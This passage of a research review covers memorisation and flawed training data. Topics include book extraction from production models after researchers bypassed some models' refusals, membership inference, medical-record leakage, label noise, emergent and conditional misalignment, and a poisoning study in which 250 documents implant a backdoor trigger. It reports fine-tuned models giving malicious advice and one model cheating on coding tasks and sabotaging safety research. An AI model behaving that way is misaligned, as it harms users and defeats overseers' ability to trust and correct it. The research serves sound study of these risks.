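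To measure memorisation of whole books, Cooper and colleagues compared a novel in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with a recent one by the same author. For example, they paired *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which came out after the model was trained. They removed quotations of older works from the newer book, including lines from Poe's "The Raven", because the model could have memorised them. They then used the highest probability of any remaining passage as the threshold for memorisation.

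These thresholds were extremely low, between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, but almost nothing of a fourth book, *Killer Instinct*. The result for *The Da Vinci Code* does not depend much on the exact threshold, since the share was still 55.6% when the researchers made the threshold 100,000 times higher. The comparison depends on how well the books match, and some authors have no new book to compare.

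Most of this memorised text would never appear in a model's output. If a model has a 10⁻²¹ probability of producing a passage, an attacker making a thousand attempts per second would need about seven times the age of the universe for a 95% chance of seeing it. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, the extractable share of *The Da Vinci Code* fell from 68.5% to 12.3% for exact copies, or 18.7% with small edits. Cooper and colleagues therefore suggest calling text "extractably memorised" only if it passes the comparison with unseen text and an attacker could obtain it within a realistic number of attempts. The distinction is useful because a copyright or privacy claim may concern either what the model has stored or what it is likely to output.

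### Books from commercial models

Researchers cannot compute these probabilities for most commercial models, so they have to rely on the text the models generate. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such models in August and September 2025. The only book text they supplied was a short opening snippet. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and in the right order. The table gives their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

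| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 at first refused to continue the text, so the researchers had to bypass their safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*.

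Memorisation is by far the most plausible explanation for passages of this length. As a check, the researchers tried a novel from July 2025, after the models' training data ended, and none of the four models could continue its opening. The results are weaker evidence about typical books, because the researchers mostly chose titles that an open model was already known to have memorised. Most attempts on the copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, and none of the models could continue the opening of *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance that was probably in their training data.

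The table is also a poor ranking of the models, because it shows single runs with different settings. GPT-4.1's safeguards stopped it after the first chapter, so it may have stored more of the book than it revealed. Even 4% of the book is about 3,200 words. All four models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Membership attacks on language models

The likelihood-ratio attack from the previous section also works on language models, but not very well. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights on web text. They used 128 comparison models for each attack, far more than most attackers could train.

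The attack had a less than 70% chance of ranking a random member above a random non-member when the models saw each document once and trained on a standard amount of text for their size (about 20 tokens per weight). The chance was highest for a model with 85 million weights and fell to 55% for the largest model. It reached 75% for a model with 140 million weights that trained on about a seventh of the standard amount, although this model also saw each document only once. Repetition made the attack more successful. The chance was 74% for a model that saw half the documents twice, compared with 62% for one that saw all of them once. Documents from late in training were also easier to identify, probably because the model had less time to forget them.

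Hayes and colleagues found no link between how easily a document can be identified as training data and how easily it can be extracted. Of the 1,000 documents that the attack rated most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. For each of these, the researchers computed the probability that the model, given the first 50 tokens, would correctly produce the next 50. Extracting even the easiest of them would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

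Membership inference tests whether an attacker can tell that a document was in the training data, while extraction tests whether the attacker can get the model to output its text. Suppose training on a document raises the probability of its ending from 1 in 10³⁰ to 1 in 10²⁵. An attacker with good comparison models could detect this 100,000-fold increase, but the model would still practically never output the ending. A failed extraction attempt therefore does not show that the document's presence in the training data is private. This conclusion may not hold for text that a model has seen many times, which is the easiest to extract.

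### How much can a model store?

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memorisation in bits. A model that gives a text the probability *p* can be used to compress it to about −log₂ *p* bits. The more a model has memorised, the shorter the compressed text. To exclude what any good model would predict, they compare the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language:

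$$\text{mem}(x)=\log_2\frac{\max\left(p_{\text{model}}(x),\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\right)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 150, the trained model has memorised 50 bits of it.

To find the most a model can memorise, the researchers trained small transformers on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They enlarged the dataset until the total number of memorised bits stopped rising. A model with 6.9 million weights levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 sequences. Across models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average limit only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight.

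Other estimates are somewhat lower. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports about 2 bits per weight for artificial facts that each appeared 1,000 times in training, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises the evidence as 2 to 4 bits. The small sets of weights that developers often add for fine-tuning can store text at a similar rate. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found at least 2 bits per added weight in one case, and longer training might have raised that figure.

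These limits rule out memorising everything. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can store 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size that trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. Its capacity averages about 0.002 bits per token, but models memorise some text more than the rest. If each token took 3 bits to store, the same capacity could in principle hold nearly 100,000 novels of 100,000 tokens each, with no room for anything else.

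Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text after carefully removing repeated passages. With small datasets, the models could complete every training passage. As the datasets grew, the success rate fell until it was almost the same as for unseen text. They conclude that, when a dataset is large enough and has no repeats, successful extraction reflects good prediction rather than memorisation. In some cases, a simple attack could still identify almost perfectly which passages were in the training data, although the researchers could not extract any of them.

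In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues argue that this doesn't make extraction unreliable evidence in general. They add that some of the supposedly unseen text may have had near-copies in the training data. The results are fairly easy to reconcile, because Morris and colleagues studied average passages that appeared once, whereas a popular novel may appear in a training set many times, in full and in quotations.

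### Personal details

Commercial chatbots can reveal training text other than books. Luo and colleagues cite work in which attackers bypassed the safeguards of deployed systems and recovered memorised passages. Ahmed and colleagues report that the longest passage recovered verbatim from ChatGPT 3.5 had slightly over 4,000 characters.

Separating memory from guessing is especially important with personal details. If a prompt contains a person's name and employer, a model may correctly guess their email address from the company's standard format. Luo and colleagues note that such clues can inflate estimates of memorisation. A random phone number is better evidence, because nothing in the prompt would reveal it.

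How much a model reveals also depends on its type. Luo and colleagues studied diffusion language models, which start with blanks and fill them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Given the same prompts, these models revealed substantially less personal information than ordinary language models. When a diffusion model fills several blanks at once, it predicts each without using its predictions for the others, which makes an exact copy less likely. In one example, a model produced a wrong email address when it filled all the blanks in one step, but produced the correct address from its training data when it used the maximum number of steps.

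### Recall or a good guess about a patient?

Medical models make the distinction harder to draw, because their purpose is to predict a patient's condition. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested one such model, EHRMamba2, in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, a study led from MIT. EHRMamba2 was trained on MIMIC-IV, a research collection of hospital records without patients' names. It treats each record as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs and test results, and predicts the next code much as a language model predicts the next word.

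In the first test, the researchers gave the model the beginning of a patient's record and compared the next 100 codes it generated with the real ones. Longer prompts led to closer matches. But the closest matches were short records of routine laboratory tests, mostly with normal results. These records are easy to predict and reveal little, so similarity alone is a poor measure of harm.

The second test covered three groups of sensitive diagnoses. The researchers removed codes directly related to the diagnosis from the prompt and generated many continuations for each patient. They flagged a patient if more than 30% of the continuations contained the diagnosis. When the prompt contained only details such as age and sex, they flagged nobody. The table shows the results when the prompt contained the first codes of the record.

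| Diagnosis | Patients who have it | Flagged with 10 codes | Flagged with 50 codes | Correct, with 50 codes | Share of affected patients found, with 50 codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 4.7% | 6 | 23 | 41% | 1.8% |
| Substance abuse | 6.7% | 49 | 162 | 58% | 8.4% |
| Mental health | 6.0% | 8 | 202 | 72% | 11.4% |

An attacker who already knows 50 codes from a patient's record could learn something sensitive about a few patients. The model missed most affected patients, but when it flagged someone for a mental health condition, it was right 72% of the time, compared with 6% for patients picked at random.

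These figures do not show how much the model memorised. One flagged patient had a very low count of a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV. Tonekaboni and colleagues consider this prediction reasonable, since HIV often lowers that count. They were more concerned about a 48-year-old whose prompt mentioned little more than a history of falls and a short emergency visit. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of the continuations, which could mean it had memorised this patient's record. But heavy drinking is a common cause of falls, so the model could also have inferred alcohol abuse from the falls.

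Feldman's subtraction would show how much of the 31% comes from memorising this patient's record. If models trained without the record predicted alcohol abuse 29% of the time, only 2 of the 31 percentage points would come from memory. If they predicted it 3% of the time, 28 points would. A correct guess can harm the patient as much as a memorised fact can, but removing the record from the training data would prevent only leaks from memory.

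### Which faults in the data matter most?

Repetition matters most for long passages. It has a strong effect on short secrets too. In a small translation model, Carlini and colleagues found that a canary that appeared once was 1,000 times as likely as chance, and after four copies the model had memorised it completely. The results for Smart Compose show that the number of copies has to be judged against the amount of other text and the number of training passes. (A later section covers experiments on removing duplicates.)

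The other serious fault is the presence of private details that nobody should have collected. Unlike the label on a mislabelled photo, these details are usually correct. But a credit card number resembles a wrong label in that no pattern in the other data predicts it, so a model can reproduce it reliably only by storing it. In a popular novel, ordinary grammar and common phrases already predict much of each sentence, and the model can learn the rest from repeated copies. A false sentence is therefore not necessarily easier to extract than a true one, and how often it appears probably matters more than whether it is wrong.

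Language models also have far less room per example than image classifiers. Storing one of ten labels takes 3.3 bits, so all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels take about 166,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per weight, a network with 1.2 million weights could hold about 26 times that, although nobody has shown that image networks have the same capacity per weight as transformers. Such a classifier can memorise every wrong label if it trains for long enough. A large language model usually sees most of its text only once or a few times and can store very little of it. An average extraction rate is therefore almost no guide to how much can be extracted from passages that appear hundreds of times.

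## How does bad training data lead to unwanted behaviour after deployment?

Bad training data causes unwanted behaviour when a model memorises errors and repeats them on similar inputs, or when it learns a general pattern from the errors and applies it to inputs that look nothing like the flawed training examples. Ordinary tests before release can miss both problems because they mostly use typical inputs and average the results.

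### Memorised errors make classifiers easier to fool

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model answer wrongly. With photos, the changes can be too small for a person to notice. A classifier can do well on ordinary test photos and still fail on most altered ones.

Fitting wrong labels can make a classifier easier to attack. If it has memorised one cat photo as a "dog", it will usually also answer "dog" for inputs in a small region around that photo. Ordinary test photos may almost never fall in that region, so a model can fit wrong labels without losing test accuracy, which is called benign overfitting. But an attacker can take a similar cat photo and change it until it falls in the region.

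Suppose a set of cat photos are so alike that an attacker could turn any of them into any other. If 5% of training labels are wrong at random, the chance that *n* such photos in the training data are all labelled correctly is 0.95ⁿ, which is 60% for 10 photos, 8% for 50 and 0.6% for 100. With 100 such photos, a classifier that fits every label will therefore almost certainly have a wrong answer within the attacker's reach.

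More data makes this problem worse if the noise rate stays the same and the model still fits all of its training data. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) proves a similar result for models that predict numbers and calls it the "curse of sample size".

### Paleka and Sanyal's theorem

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, turned the counting argument into a theorem. They define the adversarial risk of a classifier *f* as the chance that an attacker can make it answer wrongly by moving a random input *x* by a distance of at most ρ:

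$$R_\rho(f)=\Pr_x\left[\text{some } z \text{ within distance } \rho \text{ of } x \text{ has } f(z)\neq f^*(x)\right]$$

Here *f*\* gives the correct label. Take any bounded region *C* of the space of possible inputs, let μ(*C*) be the share of real inputs that fall in it, and let *N* be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover it. Suppose there are two classes and each training label is wrong with probability η. If the number of training examples *m* satisfies

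$$m\ge\frac{8N}{\mu(C)\,\eta}\log\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an adversarial risk of at least μ(*C*)/4. For example, if 100 balls cover all the data and 5% of the labels are wrong, about 158,000 examples are enough to guarantee a risk of at least 25%, with 99% certainty.

The proof starts from the balls. Two inputs in the same ball are at most ρ apart, so an attacker can turn one into the other. Some balls may contain hardly any data, but there are only *N* balls, so the nearly empty ones can't account for much of the total. Paleka and Sanyal set these aside and look at the balls with plenty of data from a single class. The chance that such a ball contains no mislabelled example of that class is roughly

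$$\left(1-\frac{\eta}{2N}\right)^{\mu(C)\,m}$$

which plays the same part as 0.95¹⁰⁰ above. When *m* is large enough, this chance is tiny even after adding it up over all the balls. Each of the balls then contains a mislabelled example, the classifier repeats the wrong label there, and every other input of that class in the ball is within the attacker's reach.

The theorem holds for any data and any training method, but it requires far more examples than anyone has, because the number of balls grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For MNIST's handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem would require about 10⁷⁸⁴ examples when the attacker can change each pixel by up to a fifth of its range. In experiments, however, wrong labels make networks trained on only 50,000 images much easier to fool.

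No proof can close this gap without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal constructed a task with *d* input numbers in which a classifier can fit about 1.01ᵈ noisy examples and still resist nearly all attacks. With 3,072 numbers per input, as in a CIFAR-10 photo, that would be about 19 trillion examples. In so many dimensions, the examples are far apart, and a classifier can in principle confine each error to a tiny region.

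Real networks evidently don't confine errors so neatly. Paleka and Sanyal suggest that the regions around memorised errors spread out in directions where there is no training data. They illustrate this with points along a line, where each region of wrong answers is shaped like a T. The narrow stem touches the line and the wide bar lies just above it. Ordinary test points are on the line and rarely land on the stem, but an attacker who moves a point slightly upwards will often reach the bar. They only conjecture that the same happens in real neural networks.

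### Human errors did less harm than random ones

Paleka and Sanyal also trained networks on the majority-vote labels that Wei and colleagues had collected from human workers. About 9% of these labels were wrong in CIFAR-10 and about 40% in CIFAR-100. Networks trained with uniform noise at the same rates were easier to fool than those trained with the human errors. On CIFAR-10, the network that had memorised the human errors was almost as robust as one trained on clean labels.

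This is probably because people mislabel unusual photos more often. The mislabelled photos had higher memorisation scores than average, which suggests that few other photos resembled them. An error on such an unusual photo puts few ordinary photos at risk, whereas uniform noise also mislabels the most common kinds of photo. Paleka and Sanyal proved that uniform noise can be almost as damaging as errors placed by an attacker, if the inputs can be altered twice as much and the training set is somewhat larger.

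*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports a similar pattern for adversarial training, a defence that trains a model on altered inputs. Wrong labels on the 5,000 easiest examples reduced accuracy on altered inputs, while wrong labels on the 5,000 hardest barely affected it. Wrong labels on either set reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Researchers disagree about how much of the problem comes from memorisation. Li and colleagues cite evidence that memorising mislabelled examples makes networks less robust. *Memorization in deep learning* instead attributes the vulnerability to networks' reliance on patterns that predict the label well but that small changes can destroy. It accepts that memorising atypical examples can do harm if they share features with the wrong class. The CIFAR-10 result fits the second view better, because a network can be easy to fool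 without memorising any wrong labels. Memorised errors seem to worsen an existing weakness, by an amount that depends on where they occur in the data. Developers can measure the combined effect only by testing networks on altered inputs.

### Wrong answers in fine-tuning data

In a language model's fine-tuning data, a wrong answer consists of many labels, one for each token. A worked solution to a maths problem may contain one mistake and dozens of correct steps, so a wrong final answer is only weak evidence that the other steps are wrong.

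In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small language models on worked solutions that all ended in a wrong answer. The solutions were a stronger model's failed attempts, one per problem. On a set of competition maths problems, training on these failed attempts improved the small models more than training on correct solutions written by people. Two of the small models reached an accuracy of 23% with the failed attempts, compared with 17% and 19% with the human solutions.

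The researchers give two explanations. Many failed attempts contain valid steps, and text written by a similar model is easier for a small model to learn from. Two results support the second explanation. The loss at the start of training was lower for the model-written solutions than for the human ones, and the small models also improved when they were trained on human solutions that another language model had reworded.

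Training on correct answers can still work much better than training on wrong ones. In Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, the small models had solved almost nothing before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the stronger model's wrong solutions raised their accuracy to 16–21%, while fine-tuning on its correct solutions raised it to 34–38%. The type of error matters too. Chandra and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models tolerated many isolated mistakes but were highly sensitive to logical errors that spoil every later step.

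These gains came from generalisation, since the models used the valid parts of flawed solutions to solve new problems. The experiments did not test whether the models also memorised the errors.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, tested how many wrong answers fine-tuning can tolerate. They trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about coding, finance, health or law, varying the share of correct examples from 10% to 90%. In finance, health and law, performance rose sharply as the correct share increased from 10% to 25%, then levelled off. The study is a poor guide to the effect of small error rates. The researchers report a dramatic loss of performance in the abstract when 10–25% of the data is wrong, but call the effect insignificant in the results section. They also used the original GPT-4o, without any fine-tuning, as the fully correct case, so part of any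 difference could come from the fine-tuning itself.

### Noisy preferences

Developers also train language models on preferences. Each example has a prompt, two replies and a label that says which reply is better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, uses the loss

$$\ell=-\log\sigma(u),\qquad u=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]$$

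where σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), *y_w* is the preferred reply to prompt *x* and *y_l* is the rejected one. The model in training gives a reply the probability π, and the model before training gives it π_ref. The constant β sets how strongly the difference counts. Training increases *u*, which makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. A wrong label swaps the two replies, so training then favours the worse one.

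Random mistakes weaken this signal without reversing it. At the start of training, *u* is zero for every pair, so all pairs pull with equal strength. If 20% of the labels are wrong, the net pull towards the better replies is 80% − 20% = 60% of what it would be with clean labels. If 40% are wrong, it is still 20%. Later in training, the wrong labels gain influence, as the mislabelled cats did.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) reports win rates for DPO on two preference datasets, Anthropic HH and UFB. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the trained model's reply.

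| Wrong preference labels | Win rate, Anthropic HH | Win rate, UFB |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.5% | 60.3% |
| 20% | 81.8% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 81.5% | 57.0% |
| 40% | 79.6% | 55.5% |

Even with 40% of the labels wrong, the win rate fell by only about 5 points. Losses were larger in other tests. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) reports that with 20% of the labels wrong, DPO's result on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of instruction following, fell by 8.7%. Both papers propose replacements for DPO, which gives the researchers some incentive to choose tests on which DPO does badly.

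In these experiments, the researchers swapped labels at random. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) notes that real preference data also contain considerable noise. Real errors may follow a pattern, however. If annotators often prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, their mistakes won't cancel out, and the model could learn to sound confident. That would be generalisation from bad data, and the model would score well for it on a test set labelled by the same annotators.

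A developer who relies on a single test can also miss the damage from random noise. In one experiment in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), more label noise slightly improved a model's accuracy at choosing the better of two existing replies, but the replies it wrote itself got worse, as measured by win rate.

### Over-memorisation

Too much training can cause similar hidden damage even when the data are good. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 maths problems with worked solutions and compared the model after three epochs and after ten.

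The two versions did about equally well on a standard test of school maths problems, but the perplexity of the reference solutions (the exponential of the average loss per token) was about 4.5 times as high after ten epochs. A maths problem usually has several valid solutions, and the longer-trained model gave very low probabilities to those that differed from the ones it had memorised. Ruan and colleagues call this over-memorisation.

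| Test | After 3 epochs | After 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| The same problems with a harmless extra sentence | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| Average of six less familiar tests | 60.2% | 58.1% |

A sentence such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together" should not affect the answer. On average, such sentences lowered accuracy by 1.5 points after three epochs of training and by 4 points after ten. The model trained for longer also produced less varied solutions. When the researchers let each version try a problem three or more times, the one trained for longer was less likely to solve it at least once.

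The differences are small, and the longer-trained model did slightly better on one of the six less familiar tests. The general pattern also appeared in other models and tasks. On a set of difficult science questions, perplexity rose from 4.8 to 40.5 over ten epochs, while accuracy stayed between 22% and 25% from the second epoch on.

Over-memorisation matters in practice because developers often keep whichever version of a model scores best on validation data, a held-out set similar to the training data. In one comparison, this rule selected the version after nine epochs, which scored 67.9% on the less familiar tests, compared with 71.3% for the version after one epoch. Ruan and colleagues recommend training for only one to four epochs and checking perplexity as well as accuracy. Averaging the weights from epochs 3 and 10 also worked well in the main experiment, scoring 78.5% on the school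 maths problems and 61.4% on the less familiar tests.

### Narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour

Some kinds of bad data affect behaviour far beyond the task in the data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley et al. fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model also began to give harmful advice, act deceptively and say that AI should enslave humans, even in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

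Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, give more detail. The training data were 6,000 coding requests with replies that contained only insecure code. After training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. On a set of questions unrelated to coding, it gave harmful or malicious answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% before. With GPT-4.1, a newer model, the rate was about 50%. (Another language model judged the answers.)

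This is generalisation, since the training data contained no advice about marriage or opinions about AI for the model to memorise. The researchers also ran two control experiments. In one they trained GPT-4o on secure code, and in the other on the same insecure code but with requests that openly asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. GPT-4o did not change in this way in either experiment. The researchers concluded that the apparent intention behind the replies matters, as well as their content.

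*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., OpenAI, 2025) found the same effect with wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law, car maintenance and maths. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

These results do not necessarily conflict with *Shape of Thought*, in which Chandra and colleagues' models benefited from wrong maths solutions. Those solutions were failed attempts to find the right answer, while Wang and colleagues had asked a model to write wrong answers on purpose. Chandra and colleagues also measured only problem-solving, so their tests would not have revealed other bad behaviour.

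To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal state into separate features. They looked for features that had become more active after training on wrong answers. The most important one was normally active on text that quoted morally dubious characters. When they strengthened this feature in the original model, it gave malicious answers. When they weakened it in the fine-tuned models, such answers became less common.

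The researchers think this happens because GPT-4o had already learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. A malicious character would give wrong advice, so making the model more like that character lowers the loss on the fine-tuning data, but it also changes what the model says about everything else. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, who supervised the research on insecure code, added that an assistant that is malicious only in Python code would be a very strange character, with few examples in the original training text. He said researchers still don't fully understand why the behaviour spreads, because networks can also learn narrow behaviours.

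Early stopping can prevent a classifier from memorising random errors, but it is unlikely to solve this problem. Betley and colleagues tracked a smaller model as it trained on insecure code. Its harmful answers on other topics and its insecure code both became more common as training continued, and the harmful answers did not appear in a separate late phase that could have been avoided by stopping early.

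Most of this research used data that language models had written for the purpose. When Wang and colleagues used ordinary text written by people, broad misbehaviour appeared only in models that had also become slightly incoherent or had shown some misbehaviour before. But Evans described to Qureshi an experiment at Anthropic in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and then tried to sabotage safety research in a real codebase. Deliberately written bad data is therefore not the only possible cause.

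### Why data filters and safety tests can miss it

Evans and his colleagues have produced a similar effect with examples that were harmless on their own. They trained a model on 90 answers about matters such as a favourite composer, each of which could apply to many people. Together, the answers matched Adolf Hitler, and the model began to identify itself as him and express his political views. A developer who checked the examples one at a time before training would find nothing to remove. The model could make the connection only because it had already learned Hitler's biography in its original training, so this is generalisation too.

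Small amounts of bad data can also have effects that standard tests don't detect. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers. Malicious answers appeared in their tests when 25% of the health advice was wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. But the feature linked to dubious characters was clearly more active even when only 5% of the data was bad, a level at which no malicious answers appeared. Monitoring such features might give an early warning, at least for problems that researchers already know how to look for.

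Rare behaviour is hard to find by sampling. Evans told Qureshi that even a 1-in-1,000 chance of serious misbehaviour would affect many people if a billion used the model. At that rate, a sample of 100 answers to each of eight questions, as in several of these studies, would have a 45% chance of containing no misbehaviour.

### Good data can hide the problem

Adding good data can reduce the bad behaviour but may not remove it. Wang and colleagues found that only 35 further training steps on secure code almost eliminated the malicious answers. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) confirmed that good data makes models behave well on the usual questions, but found that the bad behaviour can return when a prompt resembles the harmful part of the training data.

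Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish. Every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient, and the other recipes were normal. The model then gave no malicious answers to the general test questions, but when the researchers gave three of the questions a sea or fishing theme, it gave malicious answers between 1.4% and 8.7% of the time. When asked how to make money in the maritime industry, for example, it might suggest stealing cargo. Its accuracy on a standard test of truthfulness did not change.

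The results were more dramatic with insecure code. The researchers mixed it with ordinary helpful conversations and asked the test questions both normally and with an instruction to format the answer like code.

| Model | Insecure code in the training data | Malicious answers, normal questions | Malicious answers, code-like layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
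| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

A GPT-4o model trained on 90% insecure code looked almost as safe as the original on normal questions. The good conversations in its training data had limited the bad behaviour to prompts that resembled the insecure code, but had not removed it. Some misbehaviour remained even when only 5% of the data was insecure code.

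Training on good data afterwards worked better than mixing it with the bad data. After 10,000 good conversations, the rate with the code-like layout fell to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate on normal questions. A developer who ran only the standard questions would have concluded that the problem was solved.

Stating a harmless purpose for the insecure code also protected less than it first seemed to. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the earlier control experiment, in which the code was meant for teaching. GPT-4.1 behaved well on the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were malicious when the questions mentioned preparing material for a class. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect.

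A related technique, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look appropriate, and removes the instruction afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues tried this with the data about Hitler. Without the technique, the model identified as Hitler 31% of the time when prompts used the same answer format as the training data. With it, most versions did so rarely or never, but the rate rose to nearly 100% when the researchers put the training instruction back. Some instructions that only sounded similar, or said the opposite, also had an effect.

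These models combined generalisation with something close to memorisation. They had stored a link between bad behaviour and superficial details of the training prompts, such as layout or topic. But the behaviour itself went far beyond the training data, which contained no advice about stealing cargo. Ordinary tests miss this misbehaviour because testers don't know which details to include. The experiments were small and artificial, and all three remedies reduced misbehaviour overall. But developers normally train on mostly good data, so the bad examples they overlook are more likely to produce this hidden misbehaviour than the obvious kind.

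### A few hundred poisoned documents can be enough

An attacker can use training data to deliberately give a model a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to attack because they train on so much text.

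Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. They wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

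The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

Clean text seems to do little to weaken the effect of the poisoned examples, probably because it almost never contains the trigger and so rarely contradicts them, unlike the correctly labelled cats, which contradict the mislabelled ones. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset any dilution by clean text.

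The backdoor required the model to memorise much less than in the experiments on Smart Compose, where even 10,000 copies of a planted number were not enough to extract it. The random tokens differed from one document to the next, so the model did not need to store any particular sequence. It had to memorise the trigger and learn a simple rule about what follows it, which it then generalised to prompts it had never seen.

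The same pattern appeared in other attacks. Souly and colleagues continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and made it switch from English to German after a trigger. They also poisoned the fine-tuning data of Llama 3.1 8B so that it would comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. In both cases, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. For Llama, this was true even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

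Ordinary tests rarely detect a well-made backdoor. Without the trigger, the poisoned Llama models still refused harmful requests, and they usually refused them when the prompt contained a similar phrase. Their scores on standard ability tests hardly changed. A tester would have to guess the trigger or find the poisoned documents in the training data.

It is less certain that such an attack would succeed against a commercial model. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from the original training text survive the full process of turning a model into a chatbot, and they cite earlier studies with conflicting evidence. A more complex behaviour than producing gibberish, such as sabotaging a particular kind of task, might also need more documents. However, an attacker could probably get the documents into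 the training data, since much of it comes from public websites. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text could be open to manipulation.

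## How are wrong labels found, and does correcting them protect anyone?

Researchers usually find wrong labels by looking for examples where models' predictions differ from the label, then asking people to check them. Correcting the label of an otherwise ordinary record should make that record much harder to identify. Correction does little to protect records that are unusual in other ways. Removing exposed records can expose others.

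### Where wrong labels come from

Some errors are human mistakes, but many come from the way a dataset is set up. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) sorts the errors in ImageNet into four types. A label may match nothing in the photo, such as "stopwatch" for a digital watch. It may also name only one of several objects in the photo, name a class very similar to the correct one, or be too broad or too narrow, such as "mushroom" for a particular kind of mushroom. The last three types arise partly because ImageNet allows only one label per photo.

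Labels can also be missing. In Pascal VOC, a dataset in which annotators draw a box around each object, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found 1,835 missing boxes in the training images, 1,120 badly placed ones and only 29 with the wrong class.

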